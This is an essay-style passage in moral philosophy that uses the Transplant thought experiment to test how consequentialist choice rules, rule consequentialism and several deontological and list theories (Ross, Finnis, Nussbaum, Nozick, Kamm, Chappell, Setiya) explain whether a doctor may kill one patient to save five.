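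Like satisficing, the prerogative adds permissions to the maximising rule. Neither forbids bringing about the best outcome, so neither can forbid the doctor from killing Chuck as long as killing him ranks first.

### Better and worse acts, with no right or wrong

According to Alastair Norcross's scalar consequentialism, acts are better or worse depending on how good their outcomes are, and there is no fact about which acts people must do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of giving $1,000 to charity, which is better than giving $100 and worse than giving $10,000. A scalar consequentialist can refuse to say whether giving $1,000 is right or wrong.

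The doctor therefore does nothing wrong if she keeps her own organs, though giving them up would be better. She also does nothing wrong if she spares Chuck. But killing him would be better by 200 units, and adding friendship and knowledge to the list doesn't change that. Most people who object to the maximiser's verdict would object to this one too, since they don't think a doctor who refuses to kill her patient has done less than the best.

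Hooker objects that scalar consequentialists can't say that torturing people for fun is wrong, a conviction more secure than any moral theory. He adds that blame and guilt normally apply to wrong acts, so a theory without wrongness would also need a new account of when people deserve blame. A scalar consequentialist can reply that torturing someone for fun is far worse than leaving him alone, and that this is enough to guide action. She also doesn't have to say exactly how much people must give to charity, which Hooker considers the most powerful argument for the view.

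Another proposal defines wrongness in terms of punishment: an act is wrong if and only if punishing the agent would do the most good. Norcross objects that identical acts could then differ in wrongness. Suppose two doctors each kill a patient for his organs in exactly the same circumstances. Punishing one might deter other killers, while punishing the other might provoke a strike that closes the hospital. Only the first doctor would then have acted wrongly. Hooker avoids this result by revising the definition so that an act is wrong if and only if it would do the most good to punish, or at least blame, more or less any mentally competent adult who does it. Wrongness then depends on the effects of a general practice instead of a single case, which makes the proposal a form of rule consequentialism.

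### How a code protects Chuck

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker defends the view that an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation accepted it. He measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off. People who accept a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it, and expect others to follow it too.

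The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) illustrates the role of priority with two groups, one of 10,000 people and one of 100,000. In one outcome, the smaller group has 1 unit of well-being each and the larger has 10, for a total of 1,010,000. In another, the smaller group has 8 each and the larger has 9, for a total of 980,000. If the smaller group's well-being counts five times as much, the totals become 1,050,000 and 1,300,000, and the second outcome ranks higher. The entry acknowledges that any multiplier may seem arbitrary, and that giving extra weight to some people's benefits may conflict with impartiality.

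A rule consequentialist decides whether the doctor may kill Chuck by comparing a code that forbids such killings with one that permits them whenever a doctor believes they would do the most good. Suppose doctors under the permissive code carry out 100 of these operations a year. Eighty succeed, each saving a net four lives, and twenty fail, each killing the person who supplied the organs without saving anyone. The operations therefore save a net 300 lives. But patients know their doctors accept this code, and 400 people a year die of treatable illnesses because they are afraid to go to a hospital. On balance the permissive code loses 100 lives a year, or 5,000 units, so the best code forbids the operation.

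Stipulating that nobody would ever find out about this one killing could let a maximiser set aside the harm to public trust, but it makes no difference to the rule consequentialist, who asks what would follow if people in general accepted a permission to kill. Even if Chuck's doctor could keep her secret forever, patients under the permissive code would know that doctors felt free to do such things.

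The permissive code would also be hard to teach. Hooker points out that moral education starts with young children who mainly want immediate gratification, and that making them completely impartial would take enormous time and effort. It might be possible only by weakening their concern for family and friends until they cared no more about them than about strangers. A list theorist counts the weaker friendships as a loss even if people are just as cheerful, so she has an additional reason to reject the code. But she doesn't need that reason to protect Chuck, because a hedonist who values each life at 40 units finds that the permissive code loses 4,000 units a year, and she forbids the operation too.

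Rule consequentialists can also forbid some killings that are still permissible with rights on the list. When a gang threatens to murder five hostages unless the doctor kills Chuck, giving in has the better outcome. But if people generally accepted that giving in was permissible, gangs would have more reason to take hostages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who wounded five people herself and can save them only with a sixth person's organs. Adding rights, fairness or desert to the list doesn't make the transplant wrong, because the five deserve their lives as much as the sixth person does and each option violates someone's right. The encyclopedia concludes that consequentialists who want to forbid the transplant need more than new values, and suggests judging acts by rules as one option. It acknowledges that many people may be less sure about this case than about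 the others.

The doctor may keep her own organs as well. Teaching people to give up their lives whenever five strangers needed organs would be extremely burdensome, if it were possible at all. Hooker does think people have to help those in greater need, even when their sacrifices add up to a significant loss. But he adds up the sacrifices over time instead of judging each one separately. Suppose a woman loses 1 unit with each donation and saves a life worth 50. Judged separately, every donation would seem a small sacrifice, so she would have to keep donating until she had very little left. Hooker lets her stop once the donations add up to a significant sacrifice.

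### Whether trust would really break down

The argument for the prohibition depends on how people would react. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodgson, Hospers and Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in a society where everyone made moral decisions by calculating the overall good, while Singer and Lewis argued that it would not. If fear of hospitals caused only 200 deaths a year instead of 400, the permissive code in the example would save 100 lives on balance, before counting the burden of teaching it.

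John Harris's "survival lottery" (1975) makes the problem harder. Everyone receives a number, and when enough patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill. Because the procedure is public, nobody has to fear a doctor's private judgement, and each person's chance of living to old age might improve. A rule consequentialist can reply that people would resist, go into hiding, or take less care of their organs because they could get replacements. That is probably true of people as they are. But if they got used to the lottery and it saved many lives, the best code might require the doctor to kill Chuck if the computer picked him.

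Slavery raises a similar problem for a theorist who gives great weight to the higher goods of a few. In the earlier example, the gains of just over 30,000 readers outweighed the slaves' losses. Giving priority to the worst off only raises the number of readers needed, to more than 150,000 if the slaves' losses count five times as much. The best code almost certainly forbids slavery, though, because the fear and cruelty it produces would also count against it.

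### Collapse, rule worship and disaster

Critics have long suspected that rule consequentialism collapses into act consequentialism. Suppose the code forbids killing patients for their organs. If killing Chuck would do the most good, a code with an exception for cases exactly like his seems better. Adding an exception for every such case would produce a code equivalent to "do whatever has the best outcome".

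This would follow if a code's value depended only on the results of everyone obeying it perfectly. But Hooker evaluates codes by the effects of people accepting them, which include mistakes, anxiety and the effort of teaching the code. A doctor who accepted an exception for cases in which she was certain would sometimes be certain but wrong, and her patients could not tell when she was about to use it. The exception could therefore make the code worse even if every correct use of it saved four lives.

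J. J. C. Smart's charge of "rule worship" is harder to answer. Chuck's doctor knows that she is not mistaken, so why should other doctors' mistakes make what she does wrong? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests replying that people shouldn't claim permissions they would refuse to others. But the doctor can say that she would grant the same permission to anyone who really knew. A rule consequentialist can answer that society can't teach such a permission only to people who really know, since those who wrongly think they know will use it too. This explains why the permission doesn't belong in the code, but not yet why she should follow the code when she could save four more lives by breaking it.

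If the reason for having a moral code is to produce the best consequences, following it in that situation looks incoherent. Hooker thinks that defending rule consequentialism on that ground confuses which theory would be most useful to believe with which is correct. He instead defends it as the theory that best fits our firmest moral convictions and gives them an impartial justification. Someone who accepts it for this reason has no prior commitment to maximising the good, so she doesn't contradict herself by sparing Chuck. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* concludes that the problem is serious but not fatal, and that philosophers should compare the theory as a whole with its rivals. According to one rival, killing Chuck is wrong because of what the doctor does to him. A rule consequentialist has to say that it is wrong because of what would happen if people generally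 felt free to do it, which many will find less convincing.

*Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* notes that Hooker allows exceptions where following the rules would cause disaster. The doctor could therefore kill Chuck if a million people would otherwise die of a plague. But if five deaths counted as a disaster, the exception would also let her kill him in Transplant. Hooker can reply that people would fear hospitals if doctors treated every ward with five dying patients as a disaster. The line remains vague, as it does for anyone who forbids killing one person to save five but permits it to save a million. A rule consequentialist can at least decide where to draw it by asking which threshold would have the best effects if people generally accepted it.

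The verdicts below all use the same list, with *L* at 50.

| Choice rule | May the doctor kill Chuck? | May she spare him? | Must she give her own life for five patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising | Yes, she must | No | Yes |
| Satisficing, threshold 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Satisficing, threshold 200 | Yes, she must | No | Yes |
| Maximising within a limit on willpower | Yes | Only if killing him would take too much willpower | No, if it would take too much willpower |
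| Prerogative, *M* = 10 | Yes | Only if killing him would cost her at least 20 units | No, but she must for eleven |
| Scalar | Not wrong, and better than sparing him | Not wrong, but worse | No, though it would be better |
| Rule consequentialism, if the permissive code does more harm than good | No | Yes, she must | No |

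## Keeping the list under duties and prohibitions

Someone who finds the rule consequentialist's explanation unconvincing can keep an objective list and give up consequentialism. Several philosophers with long lists of goods have done this, and in each case a premise that isn't on the list forbids the operation.

### Ross's two lists

W. D. Ross gives two lists in *The Right and the Good* (1930). The first contains four things that are good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure in proportion to virtue. The fourth isn't good *for* anyone in particular, so the list isn't purely a theory of well-being. The second contains what Ross calls prima facie duties, each of which settles what a person must do unless a weightier one conflicts with it. These are duties to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness according to merit,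 improve oneself, benefit others and avoid harming them.

A maximiser recognises only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross imagines a case in which keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, with no other effects. The maximising rule requires breaking the promise, but Ross doesn't think so small a gain could justify that. He doesn't specify whether the units are pleasure, knowledge or virtue, so adding goods to the list would not affect the example.

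In Transplant, the duty to benefit the patients conflicts with the duty not to harm Chuck. Ross considers the duty not to harm more binding, and says that people would not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. That leaves open whether it is justifiable to kill one to keep five alive. Suppose that harming someone counts *k* times as heavily as an equal benefit to someone else. With *L* at 50, the doctor must spare Chuck if 50*k* exceeds 250, that is, if *k* is greater than 5. A hedonist who values each life at 40 compares 40*k* with 200 and gets the same threshold.

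*k* works arithmetically like *v*, the extra badness of a rights violation, but *k* applies only to harm the doctor would do herself. If *k* is 6 and a gang will murder five hostages unless she kills Chuck, saving them is a benefit of 250 but killing him still counts as a harm of 300, so she must refuse. A paramedic who can either stop one murder or save five people from disease compares benefits of 50 and 250, and saves the five. A theorist who put *v* in the ranking of outcomes could not get both results.

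If *k* is 6, the doctor has to kill Chuck once seven patients need his organs. Ross would not have accepted a fixed multiplier like this. He thought people had to judge the weight of conflicting duties case by case, which critics find unsystematic. His prohibition on killing can still give way when enough is at stake.

### Finnis on choosing against a good

John Finnis lists seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980): life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He holds that all seven are equally fundamental and cannot be measured on a common scale. He therefore thinks an instruction to produce the greatest total good makes no sense.

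If the outcomes share no common scale, the doctor may have no duty to kill Chuck, but she would still be free to do so. Finnis gets the prohibition from a further requirement, that people must respect every basic good in every act. They may never choose an act that in itself does nothing but damage a basic good. Killing Chuck destroys his life, and the patients survive only because of what surgeons do afterwards. Finnis does not allow benefits that depend on further acts to justify the first one. If the doctor refuses, she doesn't choose against the patients' lives, since she isn't aiming at their deaths.

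Incommensurability is still useful for answering the complaint that the prohibition gives up a greater good for a lesser one. That answer is more convincing when the choice is between life and knowledge than when it is between five lives and one.

Finnis's list doesn't forbid the killing by itself, even though practical reasonableness is one of its seven goods and respecting the other goods is part of being reasonable. The doctor can't tell whether killing Chuck would be reasonable without already knowing what reasonable people may do. And as with honouring life, merely promoting practical reasonableness could require her to kill him, so the prohibition depends on her having to respect the good in her own choices.

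### Nussbaum's thresholds

Martha Nussbaum lists capabilities, the things people are able to do and be, under ten headings: life, bodily health, bodily integrity, use of the senses and imagination, emotions, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, and control over one's environment. In *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, Qizilbash (2021) explains that everyone is entitled, as a matter of justice, to at least a threshold level of each. A country's constitution should be designed to secure these levels.

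The thresholds alone do not protect Chuck. If the doctor kills him, one person falls below the threshold for life, and if she refrains, five do, so she should operate if the aim is to have as few people as possible below it. Nussbaum treats each person as an end and each threshold as that person's own entitlement, so pushing one person below it wrongs him even if others benefit. But the patients are entitled to a threshold level of life too. The conclusion that the doctor must spare Chuck also requires the premise that pushing someone below a threshold is worse than failing to lift others above it. Bodily integrity distinguishes Chuck from the patients, since only he would be assaulted, but it provides no such distinction when assaulting one person would stop a gang from assaulting five hostages.

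Philosophers disagree about whether Nussbaum's approach is consequentialist. She has called it a "cousin of consequentialism", because it judges political arrangements by how people actually fare, and David Weinstein calls it "unequivocally consequentialism". Qizilbash thinks the answer depends on the definition. If consequentialism is a moral doctrine that requires people to maximise the good, Nussbaum rejects it. She wants citizens with different moral and religious views to be able to endorse her list, and many of them don't believe in maximising. She also doesn't have to say that, once everyone is above every threshold, more capability for everyone makes an outcome better.

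On a broader definition common in welfare economics, a view is consequentialist if it evaluates only outcomes. Nussbaum's approach can qualify, because she counts fair procedures, such as a fair trial, as part of a good outcome. Sen similarly distinguishes winning an election from winning it fairly, and these are different outcomes if the description includes how the candidate won. But on a definition this broad, an outcome can also include the fact that a doctor killed Chuck. Calling Nussbaum a consequentialist in this sense therefore leaves open whether the doctor may kill him.

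Sen gives an example in which capabilities are not all that matters. Women tend to live longer than men. Suppose that without discrimination a woman can expect to live to 77 and a man to 71, and that discrimination against women would bring both to 74. The second outcome distributes the capability for a long life more equally, and the total is 148 years either way. Sen thinks avoiding discrimination matters more here than equality.

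### Side constraints without a list

Nozick's side constraints forbid the operation without relying on any theory of well-being. They rule out certain acts before anyone compares outcomes. A doctor who otherwise wanted to maximise well-being could accept them by choosing whichever of the remaining acts produces the most well-being.

1. Exclude every act that violates someone's rights.
2. Among the remaining acts, choose one that has the best outcome.

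The first step rules out killing Chuck, whether his remaining life contains 40 units of pleasure or 50 units of several goods. Nozick doesn't accept the second step, since he doesn't think people have to maximise anything. He argued against hedonism in the same book, but he based rights on the separateness of persons and their capacity to shape their lives by their own plans.

The other theories would also go on protecting Chuck if they contained no good except pleasure.

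| Theory | What forbids the killing | With pleasure as the only good |
|---|---|---|
| Ross | The duty not to harm outweighs the duty to benefit. | The doctor would harm Chuck by taking away his future pleasure. |
| Finnis | Nobody may choose directly against a basic good. | She would be choosing against his pleasure. |
| Nussbaum | Nobody may push one person below a threshold to lift others above it. | She would push him below a minimum level of pleasure. |
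| Nozick | Rights limit which acts are open to her. | His rights would be the same. |

An objective list still matters to anyone who accepts a duty to help people. If the doctor has an hour left after her rounds, she needs to know whether a lonely patient would benefit more from company or from a sedative.

### Flourishing that includes acting well

Aristotelians are the main exception to the separation between well-being and right action. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle identifies the human good with activity in accordance with virtue over a complete life. Acting justly is then part of living well, so a full account of what is good for the doctor would include whether she may kill her patients. Aristotle also says that murder, theft and adultery are always wrong.

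A maximiser who counts virtue as one good among others will judge the doctor's loss of virtue too small to outweigh the patients' lives. An Aristotelian doctor asks what acting well requires instead of weighing these goods against each other. If it requires her to spare Chuck, the fact that more people would flourish if she killed him is not a reason to act badly.

Whether Aristotelians derive right action from well-being depends on how they describe flourishing. Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), says that an act is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it, and that virtues are traits human beings need in order to flourish. If we could describe flourishing without moral terms, as health, enjoyment and lasting friendships, we could work out which traits people need for it, and from those which acts are right. Doctors who firmly refuse to kill patients probably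 do live better in this sense, but so might a doctor who made a single secret exception. Hursthouse compares virtue to healthy habits, which give the best chance of a long life but don't guarantee one. The derivation would also explain why killing Chuck is wrong by what doctors need for their own lives, when the reason seems to lie in what is done to Chuck.

John McDowell argued in 1980 that Aristotle had no such derivation in mind, and that people need to appreciate what virtue requires before they can recognise a life as going well. On this reading, a doctor who thinks she would flourish by killing Chuck is wrong about flourishing, because the killing is unjust. This reading rules out the killing, but it presupposes an account of justice.

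Hursthouse doesn't claim to derive ethics from neutral facts either. She thinks people revise their views about virtue and flourishing piecemeal, using each to correct the other. If she is right, nobody can finish a theory of well-being before starting on a theory of right action, and the separation fails for Aristotelians. But this doesn't help maximising consequentialists, because they have to know how well lives go before they can find out which acts are right.

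### The paradox of deontology

Non-consequentialist theories must each explain why the doctor may not kill Chuck even to stop the gang from murdering five hostages. Hurley (2013) sets out this puzzle in general terms in *Paradox of Deontology*. Scheffler found such a prohibition paradoxical because the obvious explanations seem to support the opposite conclusion. If killing is wrong because killings are terrible events, five are worse than one, and if it is wrong because Chuck has dignity, the hostages have dignity too.

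The puzzle rests on the assumption that if something matters, people have reason to bring about as much of it as they can, or as little if it is bad. A defender of constraints can deny this by appealing to Pettit's distinction between honouring a value and promoting it. According to *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), Hurley connects the assumption with the standard theory of action, on which people act to bring about outcomes they want. The review concludes that if he is right, philosophers must either abandon that theory or accept consequentialism. Hurley argues at length for abandoning it.

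In *The Paradox of Deontology*, Bruns (2021) distinguishes a paradox about rationality from one about value. Even if it is rational to refuse to minimise killings, it may seem odd to value people so highly and then let more of them die. Kamm's appeal to inviolability addresses this second worry.

*Intricate Ethics*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, illustrates Kamm's argument with three people, Joe, Jim and Susan. If morality permitted someone to violate Joe's rights to protect Jim's and Susan's, all three would have a lower status, because others could permissibly use any of them in this way. Kamm (1992) writes in *Non-consequentialism, the person as an end-in-itself, and the significance of status*, "It is the permission, not any actual violation of persons, that makes this so." If the doctor refuses and the gang murders the hostages, the gang violates their rights but does not make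 them any less inviolable, since it had no permission to kill them.

Inviolability therefore differs from the goods on a list, because the doctor cannot produce more of it by killing Chuck. He and the hostages have this status if she may not kill him and lack it if she may, whatever she actually does. Killing him would save the hostages' lives, but it would not change whether they are inviolable.

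*Discerning subordination and inviolability* objects that this status sounds like mere protection from consequentialism, so Kamm needs to say more about what it consists in. Others deny that it is the only kind of status that matters, since a person whom others must save when they can also has a high status, and the prohibition gives hostages less of that. Binder (2015), in *The Coptown Case*, denies that being inviolable gives people any more dignity than having their welfare counted in the utilitarian sum. Kamm's argument also seems to need more than the claim that a high status would be good to have, since wanting people to be inviolable doesn't make them so. Her argument explains the prohibition well to someone who already accepts it, but it may not persuade anyone else.

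### What the six would agree to

The patients might reasonably care more about surviving than about being inviolable. Suppose Chuck, Ann, Ben, Cass, Dan and Eve had to decide what the doctor should do before learning which of them was healthy. Behind this veil of ignorance, each has an equal chance of being in any of the six positions. Each has a 5/6 chance of living if the doctor kills the healthy person and a 1/6 chance if she refrains. Each person's expected well-being, which equals the average for the six, is also higher if she kills.

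If all six people care only about their own prospects, they would all choose the killing. Consequentialists add that it is luck that Chuck has healthy organs and the others don't, so refusing to redistribute the organs looks like a bias towards the status quo. A defender of rights will reply that Chuck's heart is part of him and was never available for distribution.

A more general reply is that the six have not agreed to anything. A man who would have bought a raffle ticket if offered one doesn't owe its price. Chuck, who knows he is healthy, has refused. Chappell (2026), in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, suggests that people have reason to make a real agreement, in advance, to waive any non-utilitarian rights as long as others do the same. If Chuck had signed such an agreement, many deontologists might think the doctor would not violate his rights, though others would say he could still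 change his mind. But the benefit of making the agreement doesn't show that the doctor may act as if Chuck had made it.

Some deontologists concede more to the veil argument and lift the prohibition when an act improves everyone's prospects given what the agent knows. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a May 2026 post that draws on work by Kowalczyk, raises a problem for them. Pushing a suitcase will kill the person inside and save two others, and at first nobody knows who is inside. The push takes an hour, and halfway through the agent sees who it is. Pushing improved everyone's prospects when she began, but now it is worse for the person she can see. If she stops, she will have traumatised that person and saved nobody, so it would have been better never to start.

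She could refuse to start because she foresees that she will stop, but she would then give up something that improves everyone's prospects. She could instead commit herself to finishing, but she would then be bound to do what she will later consider wrong. A deontologist can avoid the problem by refusing to push from the beginning, even though everyone involved would want her to push. This is a real drawback, but it arises only when nobody knows who the victim will be, so it does not apply to Chuck's doctor, who does know.

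### What an onlooker should hope for

Another argument against constraints appeals to what a benevolent observer should want. In Chappell's Newspaper case, you read in a headline that someone has faced the footbridge choice in real life, but you don't yet know whether the agent killed one person or let five die. Chappell thinks a decent person would hope that the agent killed the one. If so, it seems strange for moral rules to matter more than what every decent onlooker hopes for.

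In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Chappell distinguishes two deontological responses. A "quiet" deontologist agrees that onlookers should hope for the killing and says only that the agent must not do it. A "robust" deontologist thinks onlookers should want the agent to respect the constraint.

Chappell thinks the quiet view makes morality something to regret, because its defenders should not want others to succeed in following it. In *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, he imagines a robot that will push a man off the footbridge if a majority of onlookers vote for it. He argues that quiet deontologists may not want to vote for the push, but they shouldn't vote against it either, since they hope it happens. By the same reasoning, he thinks they should not oppose policies such as kidney markets merely because those who adopt them would be acting wrongly. He reports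 that nearly every deontologist who commented on his argument took the quiet view, with Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions.

A quiet deontologist can reply that violating rights rarely does more good, so she can consistently encourage people to respect rights. A commenter on Chappell's summary makes this point, and Chappell broadly accepts it, though he doubts that it extends to public policy. She can also deny that the split is strange. Someone might be glad that a thief's takings paid for a stranger's operation and still think that the thief had no right to the money. The victim's complaint is against the thief, and it doesn't depend on what other people hope for. This is a better defence than Chappell allows, although it leaves constraints with less authority than many deontologists want.

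### Setiya's neutral prohibition

Kieran Setiya takes the robust view in "Must Consequentialists Kill?" (2018). He observes that when the doctor should not harm one person to benefit others, the rest of us should not want her to do it either. *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) quotes his definition of consequentialism, on which people should choose the act whose consequences they should prefer, and what they should prefer doesn't depend on who they are. Since everyone should prefer that the doctor refuse, a consequentialist in this sense can refuse too. Unlike the agent-relative rankings, Setiya's gives the doctor and the bystander the same preference. A list theorist can't derive Setiya's ranking from her list, since his ranking puts the outcome in which the hostages live below the one in which they die.

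*Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) objects that the badness has to escalate. If an ordinary killing counts as one unit of badness, and killing one person to prevent five ordinary killings is worse than all five, then it is worse than five units. But the doctor also may not kill one person to stop five others from each killing someone to prevent five ordinary killings. That act would have to be worse than 25 units, and the next in the series worse than 125. It is hard to believe that killing someone gets worse the more people it helps.

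Setiya has a different explanation. He thinks that when the five will die unless someone kills to save them, their situation is already as bad as if they were going to die, so the killing only adds a further loss. One commenter takes this to mean that killing one to prevent five killings is about as bad as six killings, which would stop the escalation. But it is hard to deny that the survival of the five is good in some respect. The same commenter adds that this reasoning might make five killings preferable to two accidental deaths that would prevent them. An anonymous commenter defending Setiya replies that such conclusions sound odd only because people assume that an outcome's value depends in a simple way on the value of its parts.

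Cox and Hammerton argue in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints. Hammerton continues to defend the agent-relative alternative in *Constraints without tears for consequentialists* (2025).

### Chappell's new paradox

Chappell's paper "Preference and Prevention" tries to refute the robust view. Applied to the hostages, his argument compares four outcomes.

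- **Five Killings:** the doctor refuses, and the gang murders the five hostages.
- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** the doctor kills Chuck, and the hostages live.
- **Failed Prevention:** the doctor kills Chuck to save the hostages, but the gang murders them anyway.
- **Six Killings:** six ordinary murders take place, none of them to prevent others.

As *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* sets it out, the argument runs roughly as follows.

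1. If the doctor must not kill Chuck, an onlooker may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention. "Vastly" means by more than the difference that one ordinary murder makes.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
4. So an onlooker may vastly prefer Five Killings to Six Killings.
5. But these two differ by exactly one ordinary murder, so nobody may vastly prefer one to the other.

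If each ordinary murder subtracts 1, Five Killings scores −5 and Six Killings −6. A robust deontologist puts One Killing to Prevent Five below −5. Failed Prevention has to score more than 1 lower than One Killing to Prevent Five, which puts it below −6. It is then worse than Six Killings, which contradicts the third step's claim that it isn't.

The second step is very plausible. Once Chuck is dead, the only remaining question is whether five more people will die, and anyone who cares about the hostages should care a great deal about that. Setiya's claim that the damage is already done might be a reason to reject this step, but rejecting it for that reason means treating the hostages' rescue as no improvement. Rejecting the third step means holding that it is worse to kill Chuck in a failed attempt to save people than to kill him for an ordinary murderer's reasons.

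A robust deontologist could instead refuse to combine the preferences. The onlooker prefers Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five because the doctor faces a choice between them and one option would wrong Chuck. Nobody is choosing between Five Killings and Six Killings. If the first preference depends on the doctor's choice, combining it with the others may not be legitimate. On this reply, what people should prefer depends on the available options, which many philosophers find hard to accept. The quiet view avoids the paradox more simply by rejecting the first step.

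### A million lives

Defenders of a prohibition also have to decide whether it has any limit. In Revised Transplant, the doctor can use Chuck's body to grow organs for a million people, but the procedure will kill him. An absolutist says she may not do it. A moderate, or threshold deontologist, says she may not kill him to save five people but may do so to save a million. Finnis is an absolutist and Ross is a moderate, while Nozick leaves open whether constraints may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

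Critics call the moderate position incoherent because in both cases the doctor sacrifices Chuck, an innocent person, for the greater good. But a strong reason can still be outweighed. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is reason enough not to stay at home with a book, but not reason enough to leave an injured stranger in the road.

Critics also ask why the line should fall at one number rather than another. A moderate can admit that she doesn't know exactly where it falls. On the simple version of Ross's view, any *k* above 5 and below a million gives the verdicts she wants, and she may be more confident of those verdicts than of any figure in between. The location of the line can also depend on the list. Suppose that *k* is 6, that Chuck and each patient have 40 units of pleasure ahead, and that he alone has friends and research worth another 180. A hedonist stops protecting him at seven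 patients, because their 280 units exceed his weighted loss of 240. A list theorist puts his weighted loss at 1,320 and protects him until there are 34 patients. The longer list gives Chuck more protection here because he has goods on it that the patients lack. If their lives were equally good, both theorists would stop at seven.

In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) argues that the moderate view can forbid each of two acts but permit doing both. Suppose one switch takes 10 units of well-being from Ann and gives 20 to Ben, and another takes 10 from Ben and gives 20 to Ann. A deontologist may forbid pressing either, since each harms one person for a somewhat greater benefit to another. But pressing both leaves Ann and Ben each 10 units better off, which seems permissible. Huemer thinks consequentialism solves the puzzle most naturally. A deontologist could reply by judging the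 two presses as a single plan that leaves nobody worse off, but would then have to say when separate acts form one plan. No such plan could compensate Chuck, because he would be dead.

Absolutists don't have to draw a line between five and a million, but they need to say something about risk. If the procedure has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing Chuck and is certain to save a million people, forbidding it seems absurd. If absolutists permit it, they presumably also permit a million such procedures on different people, and the chance that at least one of those people dies is about 63%. Finnis can answer that a doctor who takes a small risk is not choosing anyone's death. That explains why she may perform the risky procedure, but if the only way to save the million is to kill Chuck deliberately, she still has to let them die.
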